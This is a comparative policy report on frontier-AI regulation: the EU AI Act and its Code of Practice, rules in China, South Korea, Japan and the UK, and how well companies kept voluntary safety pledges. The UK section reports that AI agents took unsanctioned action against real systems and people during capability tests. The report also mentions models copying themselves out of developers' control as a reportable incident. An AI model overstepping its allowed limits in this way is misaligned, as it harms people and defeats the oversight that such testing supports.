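Whether the Act covers a model used only inside a company depends on how the company uses it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A recital adds that the Act's duties should not apply to a model a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. According to the Commission's FAQ, a model counts as being on the market if its internal use is essential for a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

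If a developer uses an unreleased model to write the software behind its public chatbot, one could argue that this work is essential for a service and that the Act therefore covers the model. A model that only helps researchers design the next model is harder to fit into the definition.

The Code partly closes the gap. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, and their frameworks must set points during development at which they run lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of training. They also commit to proceed with development and use, as well as release, only if the risks are acceptable. Model Reports must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

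Signatories also have to protect unreleased models from theft. ALLAI lists measures against software vulnerabilities, unauthorized network access and insiders. Each company sets a security goal that specifies the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

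The main weakness is that the Model Report is not due until release, so a company could use a powerful model in-house for months before the AI Office received its full risk assessment. The office should know from the notification and the framework that the model exists, and it could ask questions. California's regular summaries of internal risks, by contrast, do not depend on a release.

### Incident deadlines

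The Act requires reports "without undue delay". The Code sets fixed deadlines for these reports, starting when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of the company's control | 5 days |
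| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The developer must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signatories keep incident records for at least five years and other safety records for at least ten.

Unlike California's law, the Code makes the theft of a frontier model's weights reportable in itself, even if nobody has been hurt.

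Reporting deadlines help only if companies agree on what they have to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* argues that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives providers some leeway. For instance, a developer may struggle to tell whether its model contributed to a cyberattack if the attacker also used several other tools.

### Who signed and who refused

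TechBriefly reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the Code, while Meta publicly refused. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, also included Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, but no major Chinese developer.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It objected to other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation, and called the copyright chapter an overreach. It therefore has to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in some other way. This is the less worrying kind of partial signature from the point of view of catastrophic risk, because the safety commitments are the ones xAI accepted.

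Meta said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code's requirement for external evaluators partly supports this complaint. But Meta still had to meet its duties under the Act, so refusing to sign left it with a different kind of uncertainty. Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the European Commission reported that most relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it.

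### The calendar and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's duties arrived in stages, and the Omnibus changed some of the dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
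| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses, delayed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, delayed by 12 months |

The gap between duties and enforcement was deliberate. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* applies the chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025, but not the article on fines. A company that ignored the duties in the first year was breaking the law, but the Commission could not yet fine it.

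The extra time for older models is generous. A company that released a model in July 2025 has until August 2027 to make it comply, but one that released a model a month later had to comply immediately. The Commission's guidelines treat development after the main training run as part of the same model's life, so a company might argue that a newer version of an old model also qualifies for the later date.

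The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main purpose was to delay the duties for "high-risk AI systems" beyond the original date of 2 August 2026, because standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems are particular applications rather than general-purpose models. They include systems used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, and safety components in products such as medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the AI amendments from a larger package to pass the delay in time.

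The delay did not extend to frontier models. The threshold of 10^25 operations, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the fines stayed in place. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes and finds that none rolled back a rule already in force. Some changes made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and in some cases systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. Companies that already sold systems for generating text, images, audio or video got until the same date to mark the output of those systems as AI-generated.

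The Commission already had exclusive authority over general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, its AI Office also supervises most AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group, such as a chatbot that one subsidiary runs on another's model. The office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks the office to act against one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will.

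### What the AI Office can do

The office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a company's practices and suggest improvements. It held these throughout the first year and planned to continue or intensify them after August 2026. If the dialogues fail, the Commission has several formal powers it can use.

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documents that providers must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline for each demand. It can also request information on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model.

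*Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. It may do this if the provider's documents are not enough to show whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The office can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. A developer that refuses access can face a fine, which is the most important difference from the US system, where testing is by agreement.

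Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its documentation and copyright duties, or reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that ignores a request. During a structured dialogue, a provider can instead offer its own safeguards, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

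None of these powers amounts to prior approval, so the Commission has to act if it wants to stop a release.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A provider can be fined for breaking the Act's duties, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or failing to take a measure the Commission has requested. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

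A company that builds its product on someone else's model can prompt an investigation by complaining to the European Commission if it believes the model's provider has broken the rules. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints in July 2026. It also drafted detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, including how it would select independent experts, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

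### Disputes over the Code's drafting and the office's capacity

While the experts were writing the Code, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that large developers had privileged access to the drafters through separate workshops. Developers, meanwhile, complained that the text demanded too much. Latham & Watkins still found the final version extensive, and warned that its instructions on compliance and audit structures might conflict with companies' existing practices.

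The Commission defended the process as independent and open. It said that 13 independent experts had written the Code with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics, civil society groups and rights holders. That answers the charge that companies wrote the rules themselves, but it does not fully answer the complaint about access, because some contributors could still have had more influence than others.

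The text changed considerably. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final version had ten. By March the drafters had already dropped key performance indicators, which were specific measures of whether a company was keeping each commitment. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Having fewer commitments does not necessarily make the code weaker, because drafters can merge them. Losing the indicators mattered more, since they would have given the AI Office a simpler way to identify a company that was falling short.

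The office's capacity is a more practical concern. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but they also had to cover research, innovation and the rest of the Act. The Omnibus has since added AI systems to their workload. According to one of its recitals, the Commission should give the office adequate money, people and technology, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the recital doesn't provide any funding itself, and it leaves the EU's normal budget process unchanged.

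In November 2026, while the Commission was seeking more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders. They objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the letter, which is summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

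The Commission said before August 2026 that the office was ready, with "the structures and competencies needed for using enforcement powers" in place. The Commission does not need new legal authority to do what the letter asks, because Article 92 already lets it test a model and hire experts to help. Whether it can do so quickly enough depends on its staff, its computing resources and the number of models it has to examine at once.

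## What do China, South Korea, Japan and the UK require?

China and South Korea place binding duties on companies that offer advanced AI models. Japan has an AI statute without penalties, and the UK has no statute on frontier AI.

China controls AI services most tightly before release, but its binding rules mainly concern the content a model produces, not catastrophic risk. South Korea's law addresses the danger that people might lose control of an advanced model, but its fines are small, and the government has mostly put them on hold until at least January 2027.

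| | China | South Korea | Japan | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Generative AI services offered to the mainland public | For the safety duties, systems above 10^26 operations that meet two further tests | Businesses that develop or use AI | No category for frontier developers |
| Main duties | Control and label content; assess and file some services | Assess and reduce risks; report to the ministry | Cooperate with government policy | None specific to frontier models |
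| Who checks | Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments | Ministry of Science and ICT | Central government, through guidance and requests for information | Existing regulators; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement |
| Penalty | Suspension of service; fines under other laws | Up to 30 million won; suspension of service | None | None specific to frontier models |
| Status | In force since August 2023 | In force since January 2026, with fines mostly deferred | In force since 2025 | Promised bill not introduced |

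### China's rules for public AI services

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China (English text in AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). They have no compute or revenue threshold, so a start-up offering a chatbot has the same basic duties as a company offering a frontier model.

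The measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese company can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally for months without any duty under these rules. Because the measures regulate services rather than models, it is less clear how they apply to developers that publish a model's weights for others to download, as several leading Chinese developers do.

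Most of the duties concern content. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate material that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false information. They must take steps to prevent discrimination, use lawfully obtained training data and protect users' personal information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training, and report it to the authorities.

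Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the regulator. This category is broad enough to include most public chatbots. The measures describe a filing, not a licence, but in practice regulators have reviewed and tested services before launch. For a public chatbot, the process therefore works much like prior approval, which neither American law nor the EU AI Act requires.

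In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a technical document explaining how to do the assessment (translated by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). It covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures, and adds a check on the hardware and software supply chain that was missing from an earlier draft. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, sample at least 1,000 of them, and show that at least 90 per cent of the model's answers are acceptable. A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

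Regulators can inspect a service and require its provider to explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works. The measures leave most penalties to other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws set none, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

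### Content duties and catastrophic risk in China

Content rules can reduce catastrophic risk somewhat. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for a chemical weapon helps protect the public, whatever the filter's legal basis. But the 2023 measures do not require developers to find out whether the underlying model has that knowledge or whether a determined user could extract it. They also do not require developers to protect model weights from theft or prepare for a model that evades their control.

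TC260's document tells providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers. Its numerical requirements apply to prohibited content instead.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, also govern content and have little bearing on whether a model is safe to release. Providers must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated material that could mislead people, and add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for these labels and warn users when content appears to be AI-generated.

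China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. These provisions give developers no specific testing duty. The law's higher penalties affect companies more directly, with a maximum fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the gravest violations. AI providers can be fined under this law because the 2023 measures refer to it for penalties.

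The non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in September 2024 and updated a year later, gives much more attention to catastrophic risk. It discusses loss of control over AI and the misuse of AI to develop weapons, and recommends safeguards at different stages of a system's life.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026 along with an enforcement decree that fills in its details. The EU's duties for frontier models had already applied for more than five months by then, so Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* was wrong, for frontier models, to describe South Korea as the first country to enforce such a law.

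South Korea's AI Basic Act covers companies that develop AI and companies that build it into their products. It applies to foreign companies if their systems affect Korean users or markets, but exempts AI used only for national defence or security, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Many of its duties concern either the labelling of AI-generated content or "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions.

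South Korea has a separate safety duty for frontier models. It applies only to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use cutting-edge technology, and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect people's fundamental rights. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* in November 2025, it said it had considered international trends in choosing the compute threshold, and compared it with California's identical figure and the EU's lower one.

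The two extra criteria make the Korean category narrower than California's. They also leave more room for argument, since a developer could accept that its model passes the threshold but deny that the risks are broad enough. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the rules would cover only a very limited set of advanced models.

The operator of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, the operator must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must send the results of this work to the science minister. The aim, according to Digital Today, is to prevent major damage if highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable. This makes the duty one of the few binding rules outside the EU and the United States that address loss of control.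 Like the EU's duty to mitigate, it does not specify how far a company must reduce the risk.

### Small fines and a long grace period

The maximum fine under the Basic Act is 30 million won (about $21,000), roughly 2 per cent of California's maximum for a single violation. A company can be fined for failing to tell users it is using AI, failing to appoint a required Korean representative, refusing an inspection or ignoring a corrective order. Cooley's list of finable violations does not include failing to assess a frontier model's risks. The ministry would apparently have to order the company to correct that failure, then show that it had disobeyed, before it could impose a fine.

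Cooley notes that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. For a large developer, this is a more serious threat than the fine, because losing access to Korean customers would cost far more than $21,000.

According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, which the US International Trade Administration wrote for American exporters, the ministry has also promised to generally defer fines and investigations for at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest. The exception is serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

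In December 2025 the ministry rejected some companies' calls to suspend the duties themselves, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. Developers of covered systems therefore have legal duties now, as EU developers did before fines became possible there. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from a suspension. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the ministry's own documents, which describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

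The criticism is fair for the first year, especially because the ministry has deferred investigations as well as fines. If it had deferred only fines, officials could still have examined how developers assess their models and corrected mistakes early. Instead, the ministry may investigate only after someone has died, although the safety duty is meant to prevent such harm.

A foreign AI company without a Korean office must appoint a Korean representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or an average of at least a million daily Korean users over the last three months of that year. The representative gives the ministry someone to contact and is legally responsible for answering the government's questions and handling safety reports.

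### Proposals to strengthen the Korean law

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the act (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from Kim Seong-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current law has no adequate system for managing them. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent is authorized to do.

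The government prefers to make changes like these by amending the Basic Act or other current laws rather than passing new ones. The National AI Strategy Committee set out this preference in principles it adopted on 6 November 2026, according to Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*. Members of the current assembly had proposed 477 AI bills by 19 October, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous assembly. The committee also plans separate legislation for defence and security, which the Basic Act excludes, and a task force on superintelligence that will propose additions to the national AI plan by June 2027.

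### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, covers research, development and use of AI in general. It has no compute threshold or special category for frontier models. Companies must try to use AI effectively and cooperate with national and local policy, but the act does not require them to test a model, publish a safety framework or report an incident.

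Japan's AI act mainly assigns work to the government. It created an AI headquarters, led by the prime minister, to prepare a national AI plan. The government can also study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and issue guidance or ask companies for information. It can publicize what it finds, which gives companies some reason to cooperate, but the act does not let it fine a company that refuses.

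Japan's AI law has no penalties because it is meant to encourage AI, and the government worried that the country was falling behind in investment and use. The government chose to rely first on existing laws and voluntary guidance, and to add new regulation only where these proved inadequate. Someone who uses AI to commit fraud or misuse personal data can still be punished under Japan's criminal or privacy law.

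This approach also fits Japan's extensive use of coordination and guidance for industry, which Prabhakar and colleagues observe in Singapore as well. Guidance can work when companies value good relations with officials, and a government can revise it faster than a statute. It is less effective with a foreign developer that has few staff and little to lose in Japan. Existing laws also tend to apply after someone has caused harm, so they give developers little reason to look for dangerous capabilities before release.

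### The UK's missing bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the UK's Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. After winning, it repeated the plan in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's programme for the session of Parliament. The speech did not commit to a particular bill, and ministers had still not introduced one by September 2026.

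Prabhakar and colleagues note that, for now, the UK relies on existing regulators for each sector. The data protection regulator can act if a developer misuses personal information, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine some online services that fail to protect users from illegal content. These powers can be considerable, but none requires a developer to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control.

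The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has a large staff of specialists who study frontier AI, but Parliament has given it no powers of its own. It tests unreleased models only when developers agree, so a company can refuse access or limit what the testers see. The institute cannot order a developer to fix a problem or delay a release.

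The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can compel access. South Korea's institute also has a firmer legal basis because the Basic Act includes an article on it (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), but its job is to assess risks and develop standards, not to enforce the law.

Voluntary access has still produced important evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 account by the UK institute of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded 19 such events across ten evaluation runs. Developers may share more with technical experts who cannot punish them, which is a reason to keep testing separate from enforcement. But another regulator could be given the power to act on the institute's findings, so this does not justify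 letting developers choose whether to grant access.

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. The committee's proposal is much wider than the 2024 promise, which concerned only the most powerful models. A wider bill could deal with discrimination and privacy as well as catastrophic risk, but it would involve more departments and disputes, so it might take longer to pass. The government does not have to follow the committee's advice.

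### Canada and other countries without a frontier developer

Canada tried to pass a binding AI law earlier than most countries. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and in 2023 the government proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems. The most serious offences could have led to fines of C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever was higher. The bill expired when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, so none of these duties took effect.

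Canada is home to the AI developer Cohere, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that none of Cohere's models has reached California's compute threshold. They call jurisdictions like Canada "AI middle powers" because they have no frontier developer but have enough economic or political weight to influence how companies deploy models. Their study covers 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026.

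Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The study counts risk assessment separately from evaluation, so South Korea's legal requirement to assess risks does not count as an evaluation requirement.

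The study found that most binding duties apply to companies that deploy, buy or host AI. It also found that prohibitions concern what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do. For example, a ban on using AI for fraud lets the authorities act once someone has attempted it, but does not require the developer to reduce the model's ability to help.

Commentators disagree about whether a country in this position should try to regulate developers at all. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that middle powers have little hope of constraining American developers and should concentrate on how companies deploy models. One reason to doubt that these countries can constrain developers is that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give detailed safety documents to European customers and the minimum to everyone else.

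That argument is strongest for paperwork requirements. If a law makes a developer retrain a model or protect it better against theft, keeping a less safe version for other countries may cost more than it saves. A country with a smaller market can also block a service, as South Korea's ministry could, but its threat is weaker than the EU's because a developer can more easily give up a small market.

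### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention is a binding treaty, but its main obligations apply only to states and other parties that ratify it, not to those that have only signed. Signatories include the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan.

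The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not met that threshold by the end of 2025. Interest outside Europe has been uneven. Schwab and colleagues count 11 non-member states that negotiated the text, five of them Latin American and the rest high-income. No African state took part.

A state that ratifies the convention must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks to these, give people ways to challenge violations, and consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. A state can either apply the convention's obligations to other companies or address the risks through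 other appropriate measures.

The convention places no direct duties on frontier developers because it is an agreement between governments, each of which decides which national laws or policies to use to carry it out. It has no compute threshold, excludes national defence, and largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. A developer could be fined only under a national law, and the convention does not specify what that law must require of frontier models. States must report to a conference of the parties on what they have done, and the conference can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties.

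## What have companies promised governments, and have they kept their word?

Companies have promised governments that they will test their most capable models, protect them from theft, publish safety frameworks and report what they find. They have kept these promises only in part. The largest American developers have documented more than the other signatories, but several companies missed a deadline they had accepted. The promises are often worded too loosely to show whether a company broke them, and none of the four main pledges gave a public authority the job of checking compliance.

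| Pledge | Who made it | Main promises | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, rising to 16 | Test models, secure weights, report publicly | Effective at once | Nobody |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Google and other developers | Manage risks and report on models | None | Nobody; the OECD publishes companies' own answers |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, rising to 20 | Publish a safety framework; withhold a model if its risks are intolerable | February 2025 for the framework | Nobody |
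| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | None | An auditor working with the company |

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

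The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team major new models. They would share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and offer rewards to outsiders who reported flaws. They would develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on their models' capabilities, limits and safety tests. Finally, they would research AI's risks to society and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

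The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that trailed the leaders could have launched its best model without having to publish a report on it. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. Companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel the commitments, but the White House had never set up a way to monitor them.

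### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 through its Hiroshima Process. The code's 11 commitments cover subjects such as risk management, data protection and technical standards. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists Google among the companies that promised to comply, and quotes the code's call for them to "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Wang and colleagues note that companies did not sign the code the way they signed some national pledges, which makes it harder to say who has committed to it.

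The reporting framework began in February 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that does policy research, asks developers to complete a questionnaire on how they apply the code and publishes their answers. Because the companies all answer the same questions, outsiders can compare them more easily, but the answers are self-reported.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, are more demanding. The 16 original signatories included developers from the United States, China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada. The total later rose to 20, and a 7 February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations had joined.

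In AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below the thresholds. It also promised to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing its models. A separate paragraph restated all eight subjects of the White House commitments.

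Companies kept a lot of discretion. Each sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold information if publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Companies often revise their policies. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023 in its index *Published company policies*.

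### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

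Each company is to build four layers of oversight:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

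The promise to use an outside auditor goes further than SB 53, which does not require one. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a single auditor for all the companies or specify a testing method. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company with modest controls could pass. The findings go to the company's board, and the public may never see them.

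Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026) summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later write into law. The accord sets no deadline, so a company that has not yet hired an auditor can say that it still intends to.

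### How well companies documented the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company scored one point if its public documents gave enough evidence that it had met an indicator, and zero otherwise.

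Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the commitments.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten.

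Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score was 17 per cent according to the study's abstract, but 23 per cent according to its results. The difference matches an inconsistency in how the study scores Palantir, which gets full marks in the score table but is listed among the zeros in the text. Either way, most companies scored zero. The next lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding people who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

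The highest score was 92 per cent, for marking AI-generated content, but it was inflated by companies that made no audio or image models and so met those indicators automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 per cent, still better than the overall result for any other commitment.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish anything. A developer might guard its weights well and keep the details from potential thieves. But a reward scheme can't attract reports from outsiders who don't know about it, so the low score for rewards is stronger evidence of a broken promise than the low score for weights.

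Some scores may also be too generous, because the researchers credited a company for a helpful step even if it also did something that worked against the same goal. For example, Meta's partnerships with child protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The study also cannot show how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The seven original signatories scored an average of 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

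### Who missed the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

Soon after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, Nvidia had published a framework, but METR still listed none for the other six. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published one by then.

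The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, checked both whether the documents existed and what they contained. It found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the promise. METR does not list Meta or xAI among the companies without a framework, so a company could meet the deadline and still leave out some of what it had promised to include.

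Even when a company's safety framework is complete, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company has kept its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the twelve published frameworks and found commitments too vague to check easily.

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card, the document in which it usually describes a model's safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini said the report was missing because the release was "experimental". Google had by then offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

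The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, and contained little about safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. The document concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but had not reached a dangerous level. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google had also declined to tell Fortune whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

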